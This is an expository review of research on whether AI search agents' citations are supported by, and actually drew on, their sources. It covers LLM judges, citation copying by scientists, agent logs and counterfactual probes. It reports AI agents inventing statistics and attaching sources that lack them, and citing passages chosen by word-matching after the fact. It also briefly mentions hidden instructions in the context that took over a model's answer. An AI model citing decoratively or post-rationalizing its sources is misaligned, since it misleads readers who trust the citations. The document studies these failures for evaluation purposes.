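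Other judges have been too lenient. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human assessors on answers from 45 systems entered in a competition at TREC, a long-running conference on search technology. Across 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage, the assessors chose "no support" for 35% and GPT-4o for 18%. GPT-4o chose "no support" for only about 40% of the pairs that the assessors had marked that way. It often chose "partial support" when a passage merely shared the sentence's theme.

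The assessors made mistakes too, such as overlooking evidence in the middle of a passage or relying on what they already knew about the topic. Another person re-examined a sample of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the original assessor in 31%, so the true share of unsupported pairs was probably below 35%. Because researchers measure a judge's errors against human grades, careless grading can make the judge look worse than it is.

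A judge that gets the rate wrong can still rank systems well if it makes similar mistakes on every system. In the 2024 comparison, GPT-4o and the assessors put about nine out of ten pairs of systems in the same order. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) also reports close agreement between human rankings and those of GPT-OSS-120B, the strictest judge in the table above, although scores on individual topics varied more.

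### Correcting a measured error rate

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can correct for it. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported citations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of supported citations that it passes. The judge's flags include the unsupported citations it catches and the supported ones it wrongly rejects:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

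Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for AI evaluations.

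Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 18% of an agent's citations as unsupported. The true rate of unsupported citations is (0.18 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.55, or about 23.6%. Out of 1,000 citations, about 236 are unsupported, and the judge flags 142 of them. It also wrongly flags 38 of the 764 supported ones, for a total of 180 flags. The uncorrected rate is too low because the judge misses 94 unsupported citations but wrongly flags only 38 supported ones.

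The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people grade a sample of the same citations. A sample of 200 would contain about 47 unsupported citations, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from about 0.46 to 0.74. That range alone puts the true rate of unsupported citations anywhere between 19% and 32%. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, so the closer J is to zero, the more the formula magnifies errors in the other numbers.

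### Why one correction may not fit two models

Measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and using them for every agent saves money on human grading, but it works only if the judge's error rates are the same for all agents. The rates may differ if, for example, one agent copies sentences from its sources and another paraphrases them, because a judge that relies on matching wording will reject accurate paraphrases more often than copied sentences.

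Suppose 20% of each agent's citations are unsupported, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.60 for both. Its specificity is 0.95 for the agent that copies but 0.85 for the agent that paraphrases. The evaluator has measured only the first agent and uses its figures for both:

| | Agent that copies | Agent that paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of unsupported citations | 20% | 20% |
| Flagged by the judge | 16% | 24% |
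| After the shared correction | 20% | 34.5% |

The agents are equally accurate, but the judge's flag rates for them differ by 8 points. The correction divides this gap by a J of 0.55, which widens it to 14.5 points. The division magnifies differences in the judge's mistakes as well as any real difference between the agents.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more serious case, in which judges graded two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. One judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so its grades for Gemma were almost uninformative.

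The remedy is to have people check a random sample of each model's citations and correct each model separately. The estimator that performed best in Fiedler's tests, called PPI++, starts from the human grades:

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all citations − judge's rate in the sample).

The second term adjusts for a sample with a higher or lower share of flagged citations than the agent's citations overall. The weight λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts correlate with the human ones, and approaches zero when they are unrelated. For the agent that paraphrases, suppose people find 20.5% of 200 sampled citations unsupported, while the judge flags 25% of the sample and 24% of all the agent's citations. The best value of λ is about 0.4, so the estimate is 20.5 + 0.4 × (24 − 25), or 20.1%.

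Separate samples remove the false gap between the two agents, but they do not make up for a very poor judge. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 or 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model, with a confidence interval, and making weaker claims if J is low or differs between models.

The people who check the sample should not see the judge's verdicts first. In the TREC study, GPT-4o and the assessors agreed completely on 56% of pairs when the assessors worked independently, and on 72% when they saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. The second group of pairs covered different topics, which may explain part of the increase, but some assessors probably deferred to the label. If they did, checking a sample this way would miss some of the judge's errors.

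A more accurate judge saves more human work. For the agent that paraphrases, 200 human grades alone would give an estimate of the error rate to within about 5.5 points. Adding the judge's verdicts on thousands more citations would narrow this to about 5 points, roughly the same improvement as adding 40 human grades.

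## Citations copied without reading the source

Comparing a claim with its source doesn't show whether the author opened the source, because they may have copied both an accurate description and the reference from another paper. Scientists rarely keep records of what they read, so researchers have looked for indirect traces of copying.

### Misprints that spread

Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, found evidence of copying in misprinted references. Of about 4,300 citations of a 1973 physics paper, 196 contained misprints. If the citing authors had made these mistakes independently, nearly all the misprints would have been different, because there are thousands of ways to get a four-digit page number wrong. But there were only 45 distinct misprints, and one appeared 78 times. Most of these authors had apparently copied the reference and its misprint from another paper.

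The simplest estimate treats the first author to make each misprint as a reader of the paper, and everyone who repeated it as a non-reader. If *D* is the number of distinct misprints and *T* is the total, the proportion of readers is

*R* ≈ *D* / *T* = 45 / 196 = 23%.

This is generous to the first authors, since people who copy references also make typing errors. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, reach the same formula without assuming that the first authors were readers:

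1. On average, each misprint spread to (*T* − *D*) / *D* = 3.36 further citations.
2. People who copy a reference don't know whether it contains a misprint, so correct references should spread just as often.
3. Each reference taken from the paper itself therefore accounts for 4.36 citations, including its copies. The proportion taken from the paper is 1 / 4.36, or 23%.

Some copies contain new misprints, which hides the fact that they are copies. With *N* citations in total, the corrected formula is

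*R* = (*D* / *T*) × (*N* − *T*) / (*N* − *D*),

which gives 22%. For twelve famous physics papers, the corrected estimates range from 11% to 58%. When Simkin and Roychowdhury assumed the same *R* for all twelve, simulations gave a median of 18% and a 95% probability that it was below 34%. This is the basis for their claim that only about 20% of citers read the original. For less famous papers, which authors more often find directly, their model gives a higher proportion. They estimate an average of about 33% for one physics journal.

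### Readers who copy references

Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that authors making the same mistake by chance can't explain why one misprint appeared 78 times among 196. A typical reference has more than 50 likely misprints, and even one with a 1-in-50 chance would appear only about four times. Some authors had repeated their own misprints, and allowing for this raises the simple estimate from 23% to 29%. The citation database had also introduced errors, as 16 of the 88 misprinted references they checked were correct in the original articles.

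A more serious objection is that an author may read a paper and still copy the reference from someone else's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury consider this rare. They argue that before the internet, copying saved little effort for anyone who had the paper at hand, and that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the mistake. They concede that they cannot prove that copiers hadn't read the paper. Their argument is also weaker for famous papers, which physicists may have read as students, long before they needed to cite them.

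Another problem is that their definition of a reader includes anyone who took the reference from a trusted source, such as a major database, even if they never opened the paper. *R* therefore measures where authors got the bibliographic details. If a proportion *q* of the copiers had read the paper anyway, and everyone counted as a reader had read it too, the true proportion of readers would be *R* + (1 − *R*)*q*. With *R* at 20% and *q* at 50%, that is 60%, but *q* can't be estimated from the misprints.

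Surveys suggest much less copying, though they depend on people admitting to it. In *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), about one in ten researchers admitted to copying references from other papers' lists without reading the papers cited. Because this is a proportion of researchers rather than citations, it is not directly comparable with the misprint estimate.

Repeated errors in a quotation are better evidence of copied content. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a case in which Cole and Cole introduced three distortions when they quoted a passage from a book by Ortega. Seven later papers cited Cole and Cole and quoted the same passage, and six of them repeated all three distortions.

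### A formula missing from its source

The inverse efficiency score, a measure used in psychology, divides a person's average response time by the proportion of correct responses. Many papers credit it to a 1978 book chapter that does not contain the formula. Liesefeld and colleagues found 15 papers from 2013 that cited the chapter for the score. Only three also cited the 1983 book in which the chapter's authors printed the formula, and none cited the first study to use the score as a performance measure. The formula in most of these papers must have come from a source they did not cite. By 2023, 28 of the 31 papers that cited the chapter did so for the score.

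The advice about when to use the score changed as it passed from paper to paper. The 1983 book used the formula only to illustrate a theoretical point, and argued that accuracy matters most when people make many errors. An influential 2011 review recommended using the score only when at least 90% of responses were correct. Even James Townsend, who co-wrote the chapter, later credited the score to it. John Christie named the score in a master's thesis and helped spread the belief that it corrects for people trading accuracy for speed. Simulations have since shown that it makes this correction poorly. Christie also co-wrote the 2026 article that traces these mistakes.

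A careful reader might copy a misprinted page number, but would probably notice that the chapter does not contain the formula. Some authors may have skimmed the chapter, which discusses a ratio of energy to time that a hurried reader could mistake for the score.

### How a hypothesis became a fact

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one claim through an entire literature. The claim was that β-amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and related molecules are abnormally present in the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg collected 242 papers discussing the claim and 675 citations supporting their statements, then mapped which papers cited which. A second investigator checked the text and citations for 17% of the papers.

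The map showed three kinds of distortion, the first of which was citation bias. Four papers from one laboratory reported data that supported the claim, and six reported data that weakened or refuted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 of them. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers.

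The second was amplification, in which authors support a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it. If ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, those 14 citations create 40 chains from a paper to an experiment. Greenberg counted 220,553 chains of citations supporting the claim, and 95% of them passed through four reviews by the same research group.

Greenberg calls the third kind invention. Some authors stated as fact that β-amyloid appears before other damage to the muscle, but cited papers that had only proposed this. Of 37 citations for statements about this order of events, nine led to papers that did not discuss it, which Greenberg calls "dead end" citations. Other authors changed the meaning of a result. One study had found a related protein in only a few muscle fibres from two of five patients, and three later papers cited it as confirming the claim.

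Dead end citations most closely resemble decorative citations because the source contains no evidence for the statement. Checking whether the source supports the statement would catch them, but could miss bias and amplification. Greenberg did not establish what the citing authors had read, and suggested that many may not have known about the critical data because no review mentioned them. The study also covers only one claim, so it does not show how common these distortions are.

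### Citing to persuade

The sociologist Gilbert argued in 1977 that scientists cite earlier work partly to persuade. Moed and Garfield (2003) write in *Basic scientists cite proportionally fewer ‘authoritative’ references as their bibliographies become shorter* that Gilbert thought authors chose papers their readers already regarded as important and correct. Zuckerman replied in 1987 that an author's motive for citing a paper is separate from the cited paper's influence on the work. An author may cite a famous paper to impress readers when that paper also shaped the work.

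Moed and Garfield tested the persuasion theory by comparing short and long reference lists. They counted the most-cited 10% of works in a field as authoritative. In molecular biology, these works made up 21% of references in short lists and 44% in long ones. In engineering, the shares were 23% and 27%. They concluded that persuasion is not the main motive, because basic scientists seem to drop authoritative references first when they have to be selective. But the same figures could mean that authors pad long lists with famous papers. The short and long lists also come from different papers, which may need different kinds of references.

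In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) surveyed 9,380 authors about 17,154 references in their own papers. Respondents said 54% of the references had little or no influence on their research choices. The lowest of the five levels of influence meant that the paper "would've been very similar without this reference".

A preprint of the study, *Status drives how we cite* (2020), also reports when authors found their references. They found about 42% after the early stages of a project, while analysing data, writing or responding to reviewers. They knew the contents of these later references less well and were less influenced by them, which resembles post-rationalization in language models.

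However, the 54% is not an estimate of decorative or unread citations. An author who looks up how many people have a disease has used the source for that sentence, even if the number did not affect the research. In *The Psychology of Referencing in Psychology Journal Articles*, 49 psychologists rated every reference in one of their own papers and considered those for general background less important than those for ideas or methods. Background references can still be accurate and necessary.

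The survey also casts doubt on the idea that authors mostly cite famous papers for show. The estimated probability that a reference had a major influence was 6% for a paper with one citation and 21% for a paper with 10,000. Authors also reported knowing highly cited papers better, which is hard to reconcile with Simkin and Roychowdhury's figure of 20% because that figure comes entirely from famous papers. Authors may exaggerate how well they know their sources, but the survey makes it more plausible that many people who copied misprints had read the paper.

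### What an agent's log shows

Search agents leave a more direct record than scientists do. For each claim–citation pair, an evaluator can search the log for the cited page and record how much of it the model had received before writing the claim:

| What the log contains | What the model had | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| No trace of the page | Only its memory from training | Citing a paper from memory |
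| The page's address, but only in the text of another page | A reference and perhaps a description | Copying from another paper's reference list |
| The page as a search result | A title and perhaps a short extract | Reading a title or abstract |
| The opened page, without the relevant passage | Part of the text | Reading the wrong section |
| The relevant passage | The evidence for the claim | Reading the passage |

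Audits of scientific papers can easily miss the practice in the second row. When an author learns of a finding from a review and cites the review, that is a secondary citation. Secondary citations make up about 5% of quotations in medicine. If the author instead copies the original reference from the review, the citation may pass the audit even if the author never opened the original.

The third row needs care, because some search tools return most of a page's text and others only a sentence or two. The evaluator also has to match different addresses for the same document, such as a journal page and a PDF.

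A page opened after the model wrote a claim can't have shaped the claim's original wording. A long-running agent may also have shortened or summarized its earlier context by the time it writes. When several agents work together, one may open the page and another write the sentence. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, for example, the lead agent can request a list of the titles and addresses of pages found during the run, so it can cite a page after seeing only its title and address.

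### Tracing mistakes from agent to agent

Hirsch and colleagues, whose four types of mistake appeared earlier, used logs to find which agent introduced each mistake. An LLM judge first looked for passages in an agent's inputs that supported the sentence the agent wrote. It then checked whether the passages with citations were enough to support the sentence on their own, and whether the sentence kept the citations it needed.

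If a faulty sentence in the final report passes these checks, the method traces its supporting passages back to the agents that wrote them and repeats the checks. It stops when it finds a mistake or reaches a web page.

In one example, a research agent's note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders. The lead agent paraphrased the note accurately but dropped the citation. In another, the lead agent added details about Japanese consumers that were not in its inputs, and cited an article that discussed some of them. The details probably came from the model's training. A judge who saw only the sentence and the article might have accepted them, but the log shows that the agent had not received them.

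Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source systems on 20 research tasks. The table shows how often each kind of agent made a mistake relative to its own inputs. The last row shows how often the citations in the final report supported the sentences that needed them.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting passages from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Summarizing search results | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
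| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Drafting chapters | Not applicable | 61.6% | Not applicable |
| Lead agent | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Citation recall of the final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |

Agents made few mistakes when they worked with one page at a time. AI-Q's summaries, which combined several pages, were much less reliable than the single-page summaries in the other two systems. The systems also used different models, so the number of pages may not explain the whole gap.

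The systems also made different kinds of mistakes. Almost all the errors that Hirsch and colleagues traced in MS-Agent's reports were citation mistakes, and some of its reports cited internal notes instead of web pages. In TrajectoryKit, which used a small model throughout, 95% of the errors were unsupported statements. Its lead agent repeatedly invented a precise statistic and attached a source that did not contain it. That looks more like decorative citation than losing a link does, though a weak model could also do it by confusing its sources. TrajectoryKit's reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality.

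The tracing method tends to attribute errors to the lead agent. It works backward from the final report and stops at the first mistake, so if a research agent invents a fact and the lead agent then drops its citation, the method counts only the lead agent's mistake. It also counts the use of an uncited note as the lead agent's mistake, even if the research agent should have supplied the citation. This may help explain why the method traced most of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the lead agent, although the research agents made mistakes more than twice as often. The judge's labels are also imperfect, matching those of human annotators for 76% of the sentences they checked.

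Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's lead agent extracts from the cited pages instead of the research agents' notes, which is roughly like having an author consult the original. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the lead agent not to use uncited information raised recall by about the same amount. These gains in recall could be due to chance, because there were only 50 tasks and each recall figure had a standard error of three to four points.

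### Pages that were opened but not used

Even a complete log can't show that the model used a page. In the Berlin example, the log would look the same whether the model got the answer from Document 1 or from its training.

Logs are better evidence that a page wasn't used than that it was. If no text from a cited page reached the model, directly or through another source, the page can't have influenced the claim in that run. If this is true of 12 out of 100 citations, at least those 12 fail the test of use, but an evaluator can't tell from the log how many of the other 88 also fail. To find out, the evaluator has to change what the model reads and see whether the claim changes.

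## Tests of whether the cited source shaped the answer

Researchers test whether a model used a source by changing something and running the model again, because they can't tell from an answer or a log. They have tried adding words to a passage, changing a fact, removing passages, and altering the model's internal calculations.

### The planting probe

Wallat and colleagues started from a condition that a faithful citation should meet. Adding irrelevant text to the context should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a 2024 model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. Their probe has four steps:

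1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The experimenters choose a short phrase that carries a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different passage.
3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered passage in its context.
4. If the phrase reappears in the answer, the experimenters check whether the model now cites the altered passage for it.

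Wallat and colleagues planted a bare phrase in passages and treated a citation of an altered passage as post-rationalized, because the phrase alone is not evidence for anything. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the passage was random, 57% when it was a retrieved passage that the model had rated relevant but not cited, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

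These rates only include answers in which the phrase reappeared, which happened in 63–70% of reruns. Calculated over all reruns, the 57% would fall to 36–40%. Command R+ can also attach several citations to one phrase, so it may have added the altered passage without dropping the original source. The 57% therefore measures how often the model cites a passage containing a planted phrase under favourable conditions, not how many of its ordinary citations are unfaithful.

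### Heath Ledger and the missing control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the probe on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, requiring exactly one citation per sentence. When asked who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then appended the words "Heath Ledger plays the" from its answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode that mentions neither the actor nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

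The model might sometimes cite the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which this happens:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage, with the planted words) − P(model cites the passage, without them).

For a retrieved passage that the model did not cite, the second term is zero. Removing the planted words restores the original context exactly, and because the model always chose its most probable next token, it would repeat its original answer. For a passage taken from another question, Khan and Bhuyan had to run the control. Without the planted words, the models cited such a passage in 17 of 7,625 cases.

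The control made the most difference when the altered passage was one that the model had already cited for another sentence. If Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, the model cited these passages in 79–90% of cases. The rate without planting was 100%, because they had chosen passages that the original answer cited. The attributable rate was therefore negative, between −10 and −21 points, although the 79–90% alone would suggest that post-rationalization was very common. For example, suppose an answer cites passage 1 for Ledger's role and passage 3 for the film's release date. If the experimenter plants words about the role in passage 3, the model will probably still cite passage 3 for the date, and the looser count credits that citation to the planted words.

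Khan and Bhuyan found an attributable rate of 11–20% for these passages when they counted only citations attached to the original claim, although three of the four datasets had too few questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from the same kind of passage. They say they counted only citations for the chosen phrase, which should avoid the problem, but they did not run a control.

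### Three agents trained to give correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan used the probe to test whether RLVR, which rewards correct final answers, makes citations more faithful. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search all started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so comparing each agent with this base model controls for architecture and earlier training. The table shows Khan and Bhuyan's main measure, the attributable rate for planting in retrieved passages the model had not cited.

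| Dataset | Base model (95% confidence interval) | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% (10.4–17.8) | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (6.2–12.0) | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (11.8–18.2) | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (1.8–3.9) | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

For the base model, planting changed the citation for about 1 in 7 claims on NQ and HAGRID, 1 in 11 on QAMPARI and 1 in 35 on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages. RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which difference lowered the rate. A result from one dataset therefore does not reliably predict how a model behaves on another.

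None of the agents clearly improved on the base model. Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from it by −1.6 to +4.3 points, and none of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. R-Search had a higher rate than the base model on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically clear only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 points. R-Search's difference was not clear on any dataset when Khan and Bhuyan put the planted material in random passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

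The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. That is half the base model's rate on NQ and HAGRID, so the study could have missed a smaller but useful improvement. For instance, Search-R1's confidence interval on NQ runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2. The RAGTruth results are more precise and allow for a fall of less than one point.

Khan and Bhuyan also gave every model the same five passages and asked for a single answer, although the agents' developers had trained them to search over several turns. This kept the evidence equal, but it may have led some agents to decline questions when they would normally have searched again. Search-R1 declined 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the two models' rates come from partly different questions.

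The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because no model received the same search data without it. All four models are small, and Khan and Bhuyan always planted four words at the end of a passage, so the result does not show how larger agents cite when they choose their own sources. Still, these three agents did not become much more faithful as a by-product of training for correct answers.

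### What a moved citation shows

In the Heath Ledger example, four words were enough to change the citation, so the model probably chose which passage to cite by matching words. But it may still have used the article about Ledger to answer, because a model can take an answer from one passage and then choose a citation by a separate, cruder process. A model can also pass the probe without having used the article if it answers from memory, then looks carefully for the passage with the best evidence and cites the article both times.

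The planted words may also change how the model reaches its answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this doesn't happen, and that checking would require looking at the model's internal states. If the model relied on the planted words in the second run, its citation of the altered passage is accurate for that run but reveals little about the first.

Khan and Bhuyan raise another objection to their own interpretation. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, so the model may have been following instructions when it cited a passage that now contained the claim's words. This objection is less convincing for the Ledger example, because the planted words stop before naming the role. But four words can sometimes state a whole fact, such as "Berlin is Germany's capital". The altered passage then supports the claim, and citing it is not a mistake. Khan and Bhuyan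 did not check by hand how often the planted words stated a whole fact.

The probe is better evidence of how a model chooses citations than of where its answers come from. It shows that the choice sometimes depends on wording rather than support. But on NQ, the base model did not cite the altered passage for 86% of the claims, even though that passage repeated part of the claim.

This also limits the probe's use in training, where Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words. A model could avoid the penalty by comparing passages more carefully after writing the answer, without using them any more than before.

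### Changing a fact in the source

One test is to change a fact in the source and see whether the answer changes too. Abbas and colleagues usually changed a year, and counted a claim as coming from memory if the model repeated the original fact.

The result depends on how thoroughly the experimenter makes the change. At first, Abbas and colleagues edited the text of each passage but not its title. The text of a passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" could thus have the year changed to 2029 while the title still contained 2016. A model that copied 2016 from the title would wrongly appear to have answered from memory. After they also edited the titles and excluded questions that contained the value being changed, the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B appeared to answer from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

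The size of the change also matters:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B: claims from memory | Qwen2.5-14B: claims from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

One test changes a value in the cited source and checks whether the answer changes with it. The passages are otherwise the same for small and large changes, so the test partly measures how plausible the new value is to the model. A model that normally relies on its sources may not repeat an absurd date, so small changes are better evidence of where an answer came from.

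Earlier experiments produced conflicting results for a similar reason. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models answered from memory in 47% of cases when Longpre and colleagues replaced names in a passage, but followed the passage in 96% of cases when Xie and colleagues supplied fluent text that argued for the false answer.

Models sometimes follow a source while using their memory to question it. When edited passages stated that the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, Qwen2.5-14B gave that year, cited the passages and warned that they might contain an error. It did this in about a quarter of all its cases. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as following the source. If they were left out, the model's rate of claims from memory would rise from 13.3% to 20.0%.

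Abbas and colleagues also tested whether natural language inference classifiers, used to check for support, could pick out the claims that came from memory. The classifiers did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalization, but they had edited the passages so that none agreed with the remembered value. All 35 of Qwen2.5-7B's claims from memory had citations, and none of the cited passages contained the value in the claim. A careful judge should have flagged every claim, so the result mainly shows that these classifiers miss changed numbers. Post-rationalization is a more convincing explanation for unedited sources, which often agree with the model's memory.

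This method edits every passage that contains the value, so it tests whether the answer depended on the retrieved text as a whole. It can't show that the model used the particular passage it cited.

### Removing a source

To test one source at a time, an experimenter can remove it and measure how much less likely the model becomes to write the same statement:

effect of source *s* = log P(statement, given all sources) − log P(statement, given all sources except *s*).

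In a leave-one-out test, the experimenter removes one source and calculates how probable the model's original answer would have been without it. The model does not have to write a new answer, but the experimenter needs access to its token probabilities, which Abbas and colleagues note that the leading closed models do not provide in the form needed. The test also takes one extra calculation per source, which adds up to a lot of computation if each sentence counts as a source. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation by having a smaller model discard unpromising sources first.

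In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) remove random groups of sources. After each removal, they calculate the model's probability of generating the original statement and convert it to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). They then fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present, and each source's weight is its estimated influence. The method assumes that the effects of different sources add up and that only a few sources matter. In one example, 32 random removals were enough to estimate the weights for a context of 98 sentences.

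Removing text from the context can reveal influences that a check for support would miss, such as a sentence the model misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in the context to take over the model's answer. Their method, ContextCite, ranked these instructions as the strongest influence more than 95% of the time.

ContextCite did much worse at identifying claims made from memory. Abbas and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-7B's claims and measured its AUROC, which here is the probability that it ranks a random claim that kept the original value above a random claim that followed the edit. It scored 0.507, while guessing would score 0.5.

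Removing a document and editing it can lead to different conclusions because a model may have two sufficient grounds for the same answer. Suppose it remembers that Berlin is Germany's capital and also reads this in Document 1. If the experimenter removes the document, the model still writes "Berlin", which suggests that it didn't use the document. But if the experimenter changes the document to say Bonn, the model may write "Bonn", which suggests that it did. This pattern seems common. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of them.

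Removing the source tests whether the model needed it, while altering the source tests whether it could override what the model remembered. Neither test quite measures what produced the original answer. Abbas and colleagues conclude that even their best detector measures what a model knew more than what it used.

### When two sources say the same thing

A second source can hide the influence of the first in the same way that memory can. Suppose sources A and B both state a fact, and the model's probability of writing it depends on which of them it has:

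| Sources in the context | Probability of the statement |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| B only | 0.88 |
| A only | 0.87 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

The leave-one-out effect, using natural logarithms, is 0.02 for source A and 0.03 for source B, so neither appears to matter, but removing both has an effect of 1.50. *Jevidence* (2026) reports that leave-one-out fails in such cases and also when the model does not need the document to answer.

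Removing random groups works better here because some groups include both A and B. A linear model fitted to the four rows would give A and B almost equal weights, as would Shapley values, which average a source's effect over every order in which the sources could be added. However, *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that calculating Shapley values is feasible only for a small number of documents. The equal weights are also ambiguous, because the four probabilities could be the same whether the model took the fact from A, from B or from both.

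In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a fact needed to answer a question also appears outside the location marked as the evidence, using long documents with charts and tables. In one benchmark, this was true for 19.5% of the questions they could assess. Human reviewers found copies missing from the original annotation, which suggests a true rate of about 30–33%. In financial reports, which often repeat a figure in several statements, 14 of 26 questions had such a copy according to the original annotation.

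The researchers then covered the marked evidence with a grey box and asked four models the questions again. When the pages included a copy of the evidence, 41–56% of the correct answers stayed correct after this but became wrong once every known copy was covered. Covering only the marked evidence would have made these answers look independent of it, although they depended on the fact it contained. The percentages come from only 25–32 answers per model, on material selected to contain copies, but the effect was large for all four models.

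Search results probably contain at least as much repetition, since an agent retrieves pages about the same question. Removing every page that states the fact only shows that the answer depended on the fact, not which page the model used. Giving each page a different false value would link the new answer to one page, but it would also make sources disagree where they had agreed in the original run.

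### Tracing the citation inside the model

Van Dort and Heuss changed the model's internal calculations instead of its sources. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. They then copied selected internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how this changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence:

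score = (patched preference − preference with the unrelated document) / (preference with the supporting document − preference with the unrelated document).

A score of 1 means that the copied values fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means that they had no effect. Early in the calculation, the model appeared to mark "Uganda" in the question as a name that had also occurred in the document. Many parts of the middle layers then contributed to the decision. Disrupting a single part could remove more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring one typically recovered only 10–30%.

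The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on faithful citation, although Van Dort and Heuss had expected faithful citation to depend heavily on it. They suggest that the model may decide whether to cite through a process that runs in parallel with the one that produces the answer. This would explain how a citation can move in the planting probe while the answer stays the same.

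The experiment doesn't establish that the two processes are separate, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers. Their choice of documents may also have exaggerated the role of matching names. The unrelated sentences were about other subjects, so the model could tell the two kinds of document apart by the name alone. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. The main experiments also used one small model and one document at a time.

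It is hard to tell from a model's internal activity whether it relied on memory or on the source. *FACTUM* (2026) found that strong activity in the parts of a model that mainly apply stored knowledge helped it cite correctly. A model may need background knowledge to understand a source, so using memory does not mean it ignored the source. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues in which components that favoured memory swapped roles with those that favoured the context after a slight change in how much the two conflicted. An evaluator therefore can't assume a component identified in one experiment plays the same role in another.

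### Whether support is enough

Because it is hard to measure whether a model used a source, one could argue that readers only need to know whether the source supports the claim. A reader who opens a page and finds good evidence for a claim can rely on that evidence, however the model arrived at the claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the sources supporting a statement would be the same if another model had written it.

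This is a good argument when readers check the source and can understand it. It is weaker for people who rely on AI but lack the expertise to judge the source. Van Dort and Heuss cite research in which even misleading explanations increased trust. Knowing that the model used the source would not fully protect these readers, because the model could still have misread it. But if the model did not use the source, the citation gives them no reason to think the source guided the answer.

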